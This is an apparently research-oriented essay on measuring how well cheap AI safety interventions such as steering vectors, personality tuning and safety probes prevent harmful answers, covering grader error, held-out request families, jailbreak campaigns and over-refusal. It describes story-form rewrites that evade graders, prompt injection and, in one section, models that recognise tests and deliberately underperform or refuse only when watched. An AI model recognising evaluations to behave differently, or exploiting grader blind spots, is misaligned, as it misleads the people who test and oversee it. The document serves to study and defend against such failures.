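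Graders agree with people far more often when people label a broader set of answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders on 400 answers that included refusals. HarmBench's grader agreed with people on 88.3% of them, and the best grader, JADES, on 92.3%. Including refusals doesn't by itself explain the higher agreement, because a rubric-based version of StrongREJECT still reached 93.0% on a second set that contained none. Accuracy depends on which answers people label, so a single figure for a grader means little without that information. Even JADES flagged 3.9% to 5.8% of harmless answers as harmful, which is far too many for measuring a failure rate of 0.1% without human checks.

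### Why the intervention's own answers need checking

A safety intervention can change how a model writes as well as what it refuses. A refusal vector applied too strongly garbles answers, and personality tuning could plausibly make a model warmer or more cautious in tone. Schwinn and colleagues tested no defences, but they point to one that trains models to respond to unsafe content with meaningless text, which could make the graders' errors worse.

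Style alone can greatly change how many harmful answers a grader misses. Eiras and colleagues had another model rewrite their 100 answers as stories. A human annotator gave the rewritten answers the same labels as the originals, but HarmBench's grader missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%. WildGuard's miss rate rose from 2% to 12%, while Llama Guard 3's fell from 4% to 2%. The exact rates are uncertain because only 50 answers were harmful, but HarmBench's grader went from missing 6 of them to missing 18.

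If two models both gave harmful answers to 10% of requests, one in plain prose and the other in story form, HarmBench's grader would catch harmful answers to 8.8% of requests for the first model and 6.4% for the second. Ignoring false alarms, an intervention that only made the model tell stories would therefore appear to cut harmful answers by more than a quarter. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that such differences can even reverse the ranking of two attacks.

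Error rates measured on one set of answers may also be badly wrong for another. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) checked its grader against 859 labelled answers to jailbreak prompts. The grader missed 16.4% of the harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. With those error rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of any large set of answers, even if all of them were harmless. But on the benchmark, it flagged only 11.1% of answers to plain requests and 18.7% of answers to jailbreaks. So the measured false-alarm rate can't hold for the benchmark as a whole, and putting it into the correction formula would give a negative failure rate. The labelled answers came from different requests and partly from different models, which may explain the mismatch.

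The grader's instructions also affect the measured rate of harmful answers. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 versions of the instructions to a single grader and found harmful-answer rates between 13.3% and 37.5% for the same model, DeepSeek V3. A team should settle on the instructions before it measures the grader's accuracy, and measure again if it changes them.

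### Which answers people should read

For a test of 330 requests, the simplest plan is for two people to read every answer. At a minute per answer, this takes each person about five and a half hours, and the grader's errors no longer matter. A larger test needs a grader, and the team should measure the grader's sensitivity on the development set, using the final version of the intervention.

The labellers need the definition of harm written in the team's claim. As Kaur notes, the scoring rule defines the failure rate, so a stricter rule that counts borderline answers as harmful measures a different, higher rate. Schwinn and colleagues, for instance, counted a model's compliance as harmful even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. The labellers shouldn't see the grader's verdict or which model wrote the answer, and a third person should settle disagreements.

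The development run has to produce some harmful answers, so it should include jailbreaks that sometimes get past the intervention. People then label every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. Here is an example with 2,000 answers:

| Grader's verdict | Answers | Labelled by people | Harmful among those | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 | 140 | 140 |
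| Passed | 1,800 | 300 | 5 | 30 |

Each labelled answer in the second row stands for six, so the five missed harms become an estimated 30. The sensitivity is 140/170, or 82%. Without the weighting, it would be 140/145, or 97%. Statisticians call this error verification bias, and Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, correct for it the same way, by weighting each group by its size.

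Having people label 300 passed answers is a reasonable minimum, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty. If they find five harmful answers among the 300, the harmful share of all passed answers could be as high as 3.85% (the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval). That would mean 69 missed harms and a sensitivity of only 67%. If they labelled 900 and found 15 harmful answers, the lower limit on sensitivity would rise to about 74%.

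If the grader gives scores, the team can group the answers it passed by score band and request family, then sample at random within each group. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) describes a similar check. A person labelled 250 answers from four test conditions, with extra answers drawn from the score bands next to the grader's threshold, and the researchers weighted the results to represent the full set. Replacing the grader's labels with human ones changed the attack success rates by −3.4 to +7.2 percentage points. That didn't change the paper's conclusions about which images worked best, but shifts that large would make a claimed failure rate of 1% unreliable.

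Extra sampling near the threshold shouldn't replace sampling of answers that the grader passed confidently. A grader in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers. Choi and colleagues also found that spreading labels too evenly over groups of very different sizes makes estimates less accurate. With 200 labels, their typical error in estimating a model's accuracy was 4.56 percentage points with equal numbers per group and 2.46 with numbers proportional to group size. Most labels should therefore be allocated in proportion to the size of each band, with a smaller extra allocation near the threshold.

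### When a second grader helps

The team uses two graders and has people read every answer that either one flags. This takes some extra reading time but catches harms that one grader alone would miss.

Adding a second grader helps less than it might seem, because graders tend to miss the same answers. Of the 30 harmful answers that Jev confidently passed, Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. Adding Llama Guard 3 would therefore have halved these misses. If its errors were independent of Jev's, it would have missed only about three of the 30. The team should measure the sensitivity of the two graders together by sampling from the answers that both passed.

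Agreement between graders can't replace human labels. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their four graders were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong, and the graders' average scores didn't clearly correlate with human ratings.

### Carrying the grader's errors into the bound

In the sealed test, people should again read every flagged answer and count only the failures they confirm. This removes false alarms from the calculation. The chance that an answer is both flagged and harmful is exactly sensitivity × true rate, so

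upper bound on failure rate = upper limit on confirmed failures ÷ lower limit on sensitivity

Each limit can be wrong, so to keep 95% confidence overall, the team can compute each at 97.5%. With no confirmed failures in 330 requests, the upper limit on the rate of confirmed failures is 1.1%. Dividing that by the 67% from the example gives a bound of 1.7%, almost twice the original 0.9%. With no confirmed failures in 3,000 requests, the bound is 0.18%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 5,500 requests instead of 2,995. If the grader flags six answers out of 3,000 and people confirm one, the bound is 0.28%.

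The calculation assumes that the grader catches the same share of harmful answers in the sealed test as in the development run. Harmful answers to jailbreaks may be easier or harder to recognize than harmful answers to plain requests, so the team should measure sensitivity separately for jailbreaks and plain requests if it has enough failures. The example leaves out chance variation between requests, which a bootstrap can include by repeating the calculation on many random resamples of the development requests.

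Having people read a random sample of the sealed-test answers that the grader passed is worthwhile, but it can't replace this calculation. If they read 300 passed answers and find no harm, they can conclude only that no more than about 1% of the passed answers are harmful. Any harmful answer they find counts as a failure of the test.

Recent statistical methods try to avoid reading every flag, by estimating the false-alarm rate from a labelled sample and correcting for it. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate. With n graded answers, m₁ labelled harmful ones and m₀ labelled harmless ones, it is

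[observed(1 − observed)/n + true² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ + (1 − true)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀] / (sens + spec − 1)²

When the true rate is 1%, the sensitivity term is multiplied by 0.0001 and the specificity term by 0.98, so almost all the uncertainty from labelling comes from false alarms.

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) build a pass-or-fail test on the same model. Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 1%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. The grader would flag 2.9% of answers from a model exactly at the limit and 2% from a perfect model. With 200 labelled harmless answers, the standard error of the false-alarm rate is about one percentage point. To allow for this, the test lowers the pass mark to about 1.3% of answers flagged, so even a perfect model would normally fail. Feng, Shen and colleagues also warn that their approximations may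 be inaccurate for rare failures.

For failure rates of 10% or more, these methods can be useful. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction when people label a random sample of the test itself. It takes the share of all answers that the grader flags and subtracts the grader's average excess over the human labels in the sample. If the grader flags 15% of all answers, and in the labelled sample it flags 14% where people find 11%, the estimate is 12%. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction when the share of harmful answers in the labelled set differs from that in the test, because only that correction then remains unbiased.

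Even then, the grader may not reduce the number of labels needed. Choi and colleagues had eight models grade one another's answers to exam questions. Using labels to calibrate the grader beat having people mark a random sample in only 6 of the 56 pairs. By Lee and colleagues' formula, when the true failure rate is 1%, a grader that is equally accurate on harmful and harmless answers must be right about 99% of the time to save any labels.

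## Testing on kinds of request the tuning never covered

With enough requests and a well-checked grader, a team can put a reliable upper bound on the failure rate for one source of requests, but that bound doesn't apply to any other source. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in English and answers every one in Welsh. A test of 10,000 harmful English requests would find no failures, which gives an upper bound of 0.03%, but the failure rate on harmful Welsh requests would be 100%.

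Kaur makes the same point for any two sources of requests. Suppose a model fails on every request of one kind and on no others. If the test source almost never produces that kind and users almost always do, the test will find almost no failures, but the model will fail nearly every time in use. Good results on one source therefore put no limit on failures on another unless the team adds a linking assumption, which is a claim about how the two sources resemble each other. A distribution shift is a difference between the requests used in tuning or testing and those the model receives in use.

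### What a linking assumption has to cover

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, split the problem into parts that one can examine separately. They consider classifiers that sort inputs into two classes. Refusal fits this description if the classes are "refuse" and "answer", and an error is a request that the model puts in the wrong class. Let H be the set of classifiers that training could produce, S the source of the tested requests and T the source of the users' requests. With confidence 1 − δ, every classifier in H satisfies

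error on T ≤ error on S + ½ d(S, T) + 4√[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m] + λ

An ordinary sealed test measures the error on S. The other three terms are much harder to pin down.

Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of the requests from S and some share of those from T. The divergence, d(S, T), is twice the largest gap between those two shares for any pair. Estimating it requires the requests but no judgments of the answers. The usual method is to train a classifier to tell the two sources apart. If it mislabels only 5% of each, and H is rich enough to draw the same distinction, the divergence is about 2 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.05), or 1.8. The bound includes half the divergence, which here adds 90 percentage points. A better classifier might separate the sources more cleanly, so a low estimate doesn't prove that the divergence is low.

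The third term accounts for the error in estimating the divergence from a sample of m requests per source. It depends on v, the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can sort in every possible way. If v is 100 and m is 10,000, the term is 178 percentage points at 95% confidence. Raising m to a million reduces it to 22 points. A language model's VC dimension is presumably far above 100.

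The last term, λ, is the lowest total error on S and T that any single classifier in H can reach. To measure it, the team needs requests from T labeled with the right decisions, which it had hoped not to need.

If both sources contain only harmful requests, the rule "refuse everything" makes no errors on either, so λ is zero. The bound is still uninformative if H also contains the rule "refuse in English, answer in Welsh", because the two rules agree on every English request and disagree on every Welsh one. The divergence is then 2, its maximum, and the bound is at least 100%. To get a useful bound, the team would have to know that tuning could never produce such a rule, and nobody knows how to show that for a language model.

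When the divergence is large, the team has to test on requests from T. The model won't necessarily fail there, since it may refuse harmful requests from both sources. A test on T with zero failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate there directly, without a linking assumption.

### Benchmark requests and real traffic

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, by the words that two texts share and by numerical representations of their meaning. On both measures, benchmark requests had an average similarity of 0.18 to 0.19 with one another but less than 0.06 with the real queries. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, so a model that passes both hasn't necessarily passed a broad sample of what users send.

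This comparison is weaker evidence because its real queries came from ordinary use, not misuse. Harmful requests should look different from requests for recipes and computer code. Kaur points out that a benchmark could be far from ordinary traffic and still close to real attacks, and knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would show whether this is so.

An operator with an existing service can partly fill this gap with its own logs. It would have people label a random sample of conversations and use the harmful requests among them as one of the test sources. But the logs contain only what users have already tried, and a new service has no logs.

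### Leaving out whole request families

In practice, a team can replace a linking assumption by testing the intervention on many kinds of request, including some that played no part in building it. Medical researchers do something similar when they test a prediction model on patients from other hospitals. The team starts by listing how its users' requests could differ from those in the tuning set.

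| What may differ | Typical tuning data | A family to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Harm category | Violence, fraud, drugs | Invasion of privacy |
| Language | English | Swahili |
| Phrasing | A plain question | The same question presented as part of someone's job |
| Length | One sentence | A question at the end of a long report |
| Number of turns | One message | A request that builds up over several messages |
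| Tool use | The user types the request | An email that the model opens contains the request |
| Base model | Qwen3-8B | Mistral 7B |

The last row matters only if the team plans to apply the same recipe to another model.

Before tuning, the team sets aside whole families of requests and doesn't look at them until the intervention is final. Splitting each family at random between tuning and testing isn't enough, because the test would then contain requests very similar to the tuning examples.

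Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much worse probes perform on collections of prompts left out of their training. The probes were small classifiers that read a language model's activations and flag malicious prompts. Fomin assembled about 105,000 prompts from 18 collections, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions hidden in data that the model reads) and harmless prompts. The score was the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same collections. When Fomin left each collection out of training in turn and tested on that one, the score fell to 0.912. Across four models, the gap was between 8 and 16.5 points on a 100-point scale.

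The probes had apparently learned to recognize the collections. Several contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a collection's style revealed which kind its prompts were. A separate classifier identified the collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. The gap remained when Fomin looked only at collections containing both kinds, and several standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples, failed to close it. The test may also overstate how well the probes handle entirely new kinds of attack, since other collections of jailbreaks stayed in training when one was left out.

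Fomin's results also show why the left-out families must not be used to choose settings. Reading the activation at the last token of the user's message gave an accuracy of 43% on HarmBench and 71% on the LLMail collection. Reading it at the last token before the model's answer gave 65% and 29%. A team that chose the position with the better HarmBench score would have scored 42 points lower on LLMail than with the other position. Refusal vectors involve a similar choice.

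The one-shot patch is tuned on a single example, so its tuning set leaves out almost every kind of request. But the search for that example covered 11 harm categories, so testing on a category that didn't influence the selection requires one from outside those 11.

Because tuning takes little compute, the team can also repeat the whole procedure once for each family of requests, leaving that family out of the tuning and then testing on it. This shows how well the procedure works on a new family. These runs produce slightly different models from the one the team will deploy, so that model still needs to be tested on families left out of its own tuning.

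### Reporting each family and the worst one

Suppose a test has 30 requests in each of 11 families. Ten families produce no failures and one produces nine. The overall failure rate is 9/330, or 2.7%, but requests from the family with failures get a harmful answer 30% of the time.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, give a real example of an average hiding a failure. They tried to improve probes by adding a short text after the user's message. One version, an instruction to read the message carefully, lowered the average score for Llama 3.1 8B over nine collections by only 0.4 points. It raised the score on two collections, including HarmBench, but lowered it from 83 to 63 on Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password.

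The team should therefore report the number of requests and failures in every family, with an upper bound on each family's failure rate, and name the worst family. Kaur also recommends reporting how consistently the model refuses reworded versions of the same request, and how much more often attacks from held-out families succeed than attacks from known ones.

The worst family will look somewhat worse than it really is, because the team picks it after seeing the results. If all 11 families had a true failure rate of 1% and the team sent 100 requests from each, at least one family would have about a 60% chance of showing three or more failures. A fresh sample from the worst family will show whether it really is worse than the others. Once the team changes the intervention to fix that family, it no longer counts as left out of the tuning.

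### How many families a claim needs

A test can also support a claim about untested families, but then each family counts as one trial, no matter how many requests it contains. If 11 families drawn at random all pass, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/11), or 24%, on the share of all families that would fail.

| Families tested, all passing | Share of families that could still fail |
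|---|---|
| 11 | 24% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one of the 11 fails, the bound rises to 36%. To allow one failure and still claim a bound of 5%, a team needs 93 families instead of 59.

The number of requests needed depends on what counts as a pass. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 requests per family, or 17,641 for 59 families. Showing a rate below 10% takes 29 per family, or 1,711 in total. The smaller test could miss a family in which one request in twenty gets a harmful answer, but it would catch most families in which the intervention doesn't work at all. For a cheaply tuned intervention that nobody has tried outside English, it is probably more useful to find those families first.

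Each of these family tests has up to a 5% chance of passing a family that should fail. Allowing for this raises the bound for 11 families from 24% to 25%, and raises the number of families needed for a bound of 5% from 59 to 62.

These calculations assume that the team draws families at random from a larger population, but researchers usually test the families that come to mind. Those are often the ones that earlier papers described and that developers have already trained their models to handle. The intervention could easily fail more often on families that nobody thought of. In that case, 59 passes would show that it works on 59 kinds of request but would give no upper bound on its failure rate for the rest.

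A team can make the assumption true for a narrower claim. It could combine ten harm categories, six languages and five formats into a list of 300 families, then draw 59 at random. If all of them passed, it could say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the list would fail. This holds even if some families on the list resemble each other, because the calculation only requires a random draw. The claim would not cover anything outside the list, such as a seventh language.

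If 5% of the families fail, they could account for almost none of a service's harmful traffic or for most of it. The failure rate also depends on how finely the team divides the families. Splitting one family into ten dialects would add nine passes without making the test much broader, which is another reason to write the list before testing.

### How well steering and personality tuning carry over

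Researchers have tested few cheaply tuned interventions on this many families. The evidence suggests that their effects often carry over to new kinds of request, but how much is hard to predict.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering vectors on 40 data sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about personal traits and opinions, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built each vector under a standard prompt, then applied it after adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. Vectors that worked well under the standard prompt generally also worked well under the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama 2 7B and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5 14B.

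A rank correlation measures only whether the vectors keep their order, so it would still be 1 if every vector lost half its effect. On average, the effect was weaker under the changed prompts, particularly for Qwen. Transfer also tended to be worse when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts, although this relation was weak. The relation is still a concern for refusal, because an operator adds a refusal vector for situations in which the model doesn't refuse by itself.

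Vectors can fail even without a shift in the kind of request. Tan and colleagues found that on some data sets, the vector pushed almost half of the inputs in the wrong direction. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) built vectors from 20 pairs of examples for four behaviours, including refusal, on three newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For three of the four behaviours, the standard vector had the wrong sign at most layers, so adding it tended to produce the opposite of the intended behaviour.

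They trace the problem to a few directions in which tiny changes to the vector have large effects that vary from input to input. These directions made up 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, and removing them improved the generated text in all 25 conditions they tested. Their test prompts were new but of the same kind as the tuning examples, so the result doesn't show how the vector would perform on a new kind of request, with or without those directions. It does suggest checking the sign of the effect separately for each kind of request, because a vector that strengthens refusal in one could weaken it in another.

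Personality tuning has the broadest evidence across base models. It also substantially reduced attack success rates on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with the settings chosen on Qwen3-8B. For Mistral, Merzouk and colleagues report an average reduction of 82% over direct requests and the five jailbreaks. The smallest reduction, 58%, was for direct requests, the simplest of the six, so a team that tested only the attacks it expected to be hardest would have missed it.

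Three models are also a small sample. Even if they had been drawn at random from all open models, three successes would be compatible with failure on up to 63% of the rest. Le and colleagues found that an earlier version of the method did little for Llama 2, so the current version may also be weak on some models.

### Adapting to new attacks from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer who has seen one example of a new jailbreak can block others like it. The tests covered six jailbreak strategies and three language models, each with a separate guard model that screened incoming prompts. The best method, fine-tuning the guard on the examples, reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks that used the same strategies and by 93.6% on altered versions of those strategies.

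The second figure is impressive, but it covers only variants of attacks already used to adapt the guard. A variant might use a different encoding or add an instruction while keeping the same underlying strategy. To test transfer to a new strategy, one would adapt the guard to five of the six strategies and test it on the sixth.

The method also used far more than one example per strategy. Another language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each observed attack, and the guard trained on those along with harmless prompts. The average attack success rate over both test sets was about 1.3% with the imitations and 12% without them. Needing the imitations doesn't make the method less useful, because they cost little to produce. But they probably account for much of its success, and they may not help against a family of attacks they don't resemble.

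### Safety classifiers and probes on new prompts

Several recent studies have tested classifiers on prompts unlike their training data. These classifiers decide whether to block a prompt, so they are safety interventions too, though most learned from much larger tuning sets.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public guard models on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 newly written ones. The most accurate model overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91.0% of the published prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy was only 6.5 points lower on the new prompts, but it was not among the three most accurate models, and it sometimes wrote harmful content instead of giving a verdict.

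The two sets of prompts differed in more than novelty. At least 500 of the published prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the new ones, so a guard that tends to let prompts through would do worse on the new set for that reason alone. This can explain only a little of Qwen3Guard's drop, because even if all of its roughly 117 errors on the published prompts were missed attacks, it caught more than four fifths of the attacks in that set. The new prompts may have been harder. More than half of them were requests presented as research or business, so they are better evidence about those two kinds of request than about new prompts in general.

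An intervention tuned on short inputs can fail on long ones. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini (2026)* describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short inputs did not generalize to long ones, and achieving similar results by training on long inputs cost more than ten times as much. Tuning sets made up of short sentences or single questions don't cover long inputs either, so a team whose users upload documents should test long inputs separately.

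David and Fomin's other results are more encouraging. They added an instruction telling the model to classify the user's message as malicious or harmless, then tested the probes on collections left out of training. The average score rose by 3.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 for Qwen 3.5 9B, whose score was already close to the maximum. Scores rose in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and collection. An instruction with the meaningless labels "A" and "B" did about as well, so the gain came mainly from asking for a classification rather than naming the kind of danger. This is good evidence that a small change can help on new kinds of prompt, but the gains are smaller than the gap of at least eight points Fomin measured between familiar and new collections.

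### Requests chosen to defeat the intervention

The limits on families and failure rates assume that requests arrive more or less at random, but an attacker looks for the requests that work. If 5% of families fail, an attacker needs to find only one of them and can then use it every time. Fomin cites a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues got past twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

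An attack developed against the original model is a weak test of a modified one. In the personality-tuning experiments, GCG and AutoPrompt searched the tuned model itself for weaknesses. But Merzouk and colleagues did not design an attack around the personality questionnaire, which would be the obvious next target for someone who knew how the method worked.

Skilled testers should know how the intervention works and have time to adapt to it. Each campaign still counts as one trial, and a second trial means starting again with a different person, or a new random seed for an automated attack, and no shared information. Let q₁ and q₀ be the chances that a campaign succeeds against a model that is too risky to release and against an acceptable one. If n independent campaigns all fail, Kaur's measure of the evidence in the model's favour, in bits, is

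evidence = n × log₂[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]

Each bit of evidence halves the odds that the model is too risky. If a testing campaign has a 0.9 chance of succeeding against a model that is too risky (q₁) and a 0.1 chance against one that isn't (q₀), one failed campaign provides 3.17 bits. If both chances are 0.9, a failed campaign provides none, because failure is equally likely against either kind of model. If they are 0.9 and 0.85, five failed campaigns provide only 2.92 bits.

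To estimate q₁, the team needs a positive control, a model it knows to be vulnerable. Without one, a failed campaign could mean that the intervention works or that the testers weren't very good. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Estimating q₀ is harder because the team needs a model that it already has good reason to consider acceptable.

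A few control campaigns leave a lot of uncertainty about q₁ and q₀. If ten independent campaigns all succeed against the vulnerable model and ten all fail against the acceptable one, the 95% limits are 74% or more for q₁ and 26% or less for q₀. At those limits, one failed campaign against the new model provides only 1.5 bits of evidence that it is acceptable, so a team that needs strong evidence would have to run several.

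The control also has to be realistically hard to break. Almost any campaign would succeed against a model that had lost its refusals through fine-tuning, so success there doesn't show that the testers could find a subtle weakness. A better control might be a copy of the modified model that refuses everything except one family of requests, which the testers would have to find. If most of them miss it, their failure to break the real model is weak evidence that it is safe.

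When a campaign does succeed, the team can adapt the intervention to the new attack, using an approach like the one Peng and colleagues tested. This is reasonable if a single harmful answer does little damage and the team can detect it quickly. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it may be inadequate if a single answer could cause serious harm.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Kaur cites evidence that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect, and a model that refuses more carefully when it detects a test would similarly distort the results of a refusal benchmark. Benchmark requests could be fairly easy to recognize, since they are much more like one another than like ordinary queries. Some may also have been in the model's training data.

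Suppose a model recognizes 90% of test requests as tests and refuses all of those, but never mistakes a real user's request for a test. Its measured failure rate will be a tenth of its failure rate in use. If it had no failures on 330 test requests, the upper bound on its failure rate in use would be about 9% instead of 0.9%.

Adding more requests of the same kind doesn't solve the problem of a model recognising that it is being tested. In the extreme case, the model judges once whether it is in a test and then follows the same policy throughout, so thousands of refusals would reflect that single judgement. Recognising the test can also make a positive control misleading. If the new model detects the test but the vulnerable model doesn't, the success rate on the control will be too high to use for the new model.

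A team can look for signs that a model recognizes tests by sending it the same harmful requests both alone, as in most benchmarks, and in realistic sessions with the service's own system prompt, earlier messages and ordinary typing errors. If the model fails more often in the realistic sessions, it may be recognizing the bare requests as tests, or the extra text may be weakening its refusals. Repeating the requests in obviously artificial conversations of the same length would help distinguish these explanations. Equal failure rates in all three settings would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the model might recognize the realistic sessions as tests too.

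## Comparing with controls and measuring lost helpfulness

A model that answers every message with "I can't help with that" would pass all of these tests, because it would never give a harmful answer in any language or format, even to an expert trying to get one. So a low failure rate doesn't show how much helpfulness the model lost. It also doesn't show whether the content of the tuning set caused the improvement, since any equally large change to the model might have had the same effect.

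### What to compare the intervention with

The minimum comparison is with the untouched model, using the same requests, system prompt, sampling settings and grader. Without it, readers can't tell whether a failure rate of 2% is better or worse than before the intervention.

The team should also test the untouched model with a plain safety instruction in its system prompt. An instruction takes almost no effort to add, so an intervention that does no better is hardly worth deploying. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of making two Gemma 2 models express a concept. No steering method had a stronger effect than a written prompt without causing more side effects. On the smaller model, a vector computed, like the refusal vector, as the difference between two averages raised the concept score by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the prompt raised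 it by 0.96. The vector also lowered fluency by 0.26, compared with 0.01 for the prompt.

The concepts in that study were ordinary topics, and refusal may differ because a jailbreak can tell the model to ignore its instructions. The result is still a good reason to run the comparison. Merzouk and colleagues tested their models with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", so their figures don't show how much a safety instruction would have achieved.

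The third control is a sham version of the intervention, which uses the same procedure at the same strength but with scrambled content. For fine-tuning, that could mean training on the same statements for the same number of updates, but with the answers shuffled. A team that only wants to deploy one finished model can skip this control. It matters more to someone who plans to reuse the method or wants to predict which requests the method will help with.

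### Reversed and shuffled personality statements

The two personality-tuning papers ran sham versions and reached different results. Le and colleagues retrained Llama 3 with every answer reversed, so that it agreed with malicious statements and disagreed with kind ones. TAP jailbreak attacks succeeded 38% of the time against this model, compared with 26% against the untouched model and 6% against the one trained on the unreversed answers. They conclude that the chosen traits, not just the training procedure, make the model more robust.

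The results under the other three attacks are weaker evidence for this. The reversed version was only one or two points worse than the untouched model under AutoPrompt and AutoDAN, and it was seven points better under GCG. But it was far less robust than the normal version under all four attacks, so the answers clearly mattered.

Merzouk and colleagues found that training Qwen3-8B with reversed answers, shuffled answers, or statements about art, intellect and sociability could bring the attack success rate down to a low level, but these versions lost far more general ability. This suggests that latent adversarial training can reduce harmful answers whatever the statements are about, perhaps by damaging the model until it can't follow instructions well enough to write a usable answer to a harmful request. If so, the right statements mainly preserve the model's ability while the training makes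 it refuse.

Both results could be correct, because the studies used different base models, statements and stopping rules. Le and colleagues report one result for each version, while Merzouk and colleagues compared versions at the point where each reached a 5% attack success rate. A reversed version might first become less safe and then, with more training, become too damaged to be dangerous. Training the same base model on each set of statements, and measuring safety and ability after every round, would show whether this happens.

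In Merzouk and colleagues' main version, the right answer is always "I do not agree with this statement", so the model could learn to disagree without reading the statement. The reversed and shuffled versions mix agreement with disagreement, so they differ from the main version in more than content. A further control that pairs 66 neutral statements with the same disagreement would show whether the effect comes from the statements' content or from disagreement alone. Le and colleagues' results on Llama 3 are already some evidence that disagreement alone is not enough. Their reversed set taught the model to disagree with 45 statements, compared with 21 in the normal set, but it worked much worse.

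### Steering vectors of equal strength

For a steering vector, the obvious sham is a random direction of the same length. But a model reacts much more strongly to some directions than to others, so equal length doesn't mean equal strength. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, instead match how much each vector changes the model's output on unrelated, neutral prompts:

off-target change = average over neutral prompts of Σ p(t) · log[p(t)/q(t)]

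The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares p(t), the probability of token t without the vector, with q(t), its probability with the vector. For small vectors, the divergence grows with the square of the vector's length. If the real direction produces four times as much divergence as a random one at the same length, the random vector has to be twice as long to match it.

Researchers tested a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistaken claims. Compared at the same amount of off-target change, 320 random directions had on average 26.5% of the vector's effect, and none matched it. So about a quarter of the effect needed no information about the behaviour.

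The team made another 320 directions from the same pairs of examples, but swapped the two members of each pair at random. Four of these directions had a larger effect than the real vector, which was enough for the real vector to miss the significance threshold the team had set in advance. All four pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector, with cosine similarities between 0.80 and 0.93. A quarter of the shuffled directions had a similarity to the real vector above 0.5.

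Shuffling therefore removed much less content than one would expect. If most pairs differ along the same line, a random mixture of their differences still lies largely along that line, in one direction or the other. The mixture is short because many differences cancel, but scaling it to the same strength as the real direction removes that difference in length. Using more pairs doesn't help. A team that uses this control should report how similar each shuffled direction is to the real one.

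This also affects how to read Raj's controls. At each of 109 frozen settings, Raj tested 20 random directions of equal length, 20 shuffled ones and 20 random ones with a similar off-target change. All three controls had an average effect close to zero, far below that of the real vectors. For the shuffled directions, this is weak evidence, because directions pointing towards the real vector cancel those pointing away from it. A better measure is how often the real vector beat at least 19 of its 20 shuffled versions. It did so at 72.5% of all settings, but at only 53% of those on Llama 3.1.

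Luo and colleagues also checked whether their vector did what its name implied. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user was wrong and another in which the user was right. They tested two models with two scoring methods each. The vector improved the score in all four cases when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of them when the user was right, which suggests that the vector had simply made the models more inclined to contradict people. The equivalent check for a safety intervention uses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

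### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is most likely on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how a poison works in a detective novel. Both personality-tuning papers measure it on OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of 1,000 harmless prompts that look toxic and were chosen because widely used models tend to refuse them. Refusal rates on this set are therefore far higher than in ordinary use.

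| Model | Untouched | Personality tuning | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | not reported | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 66% | 99% |

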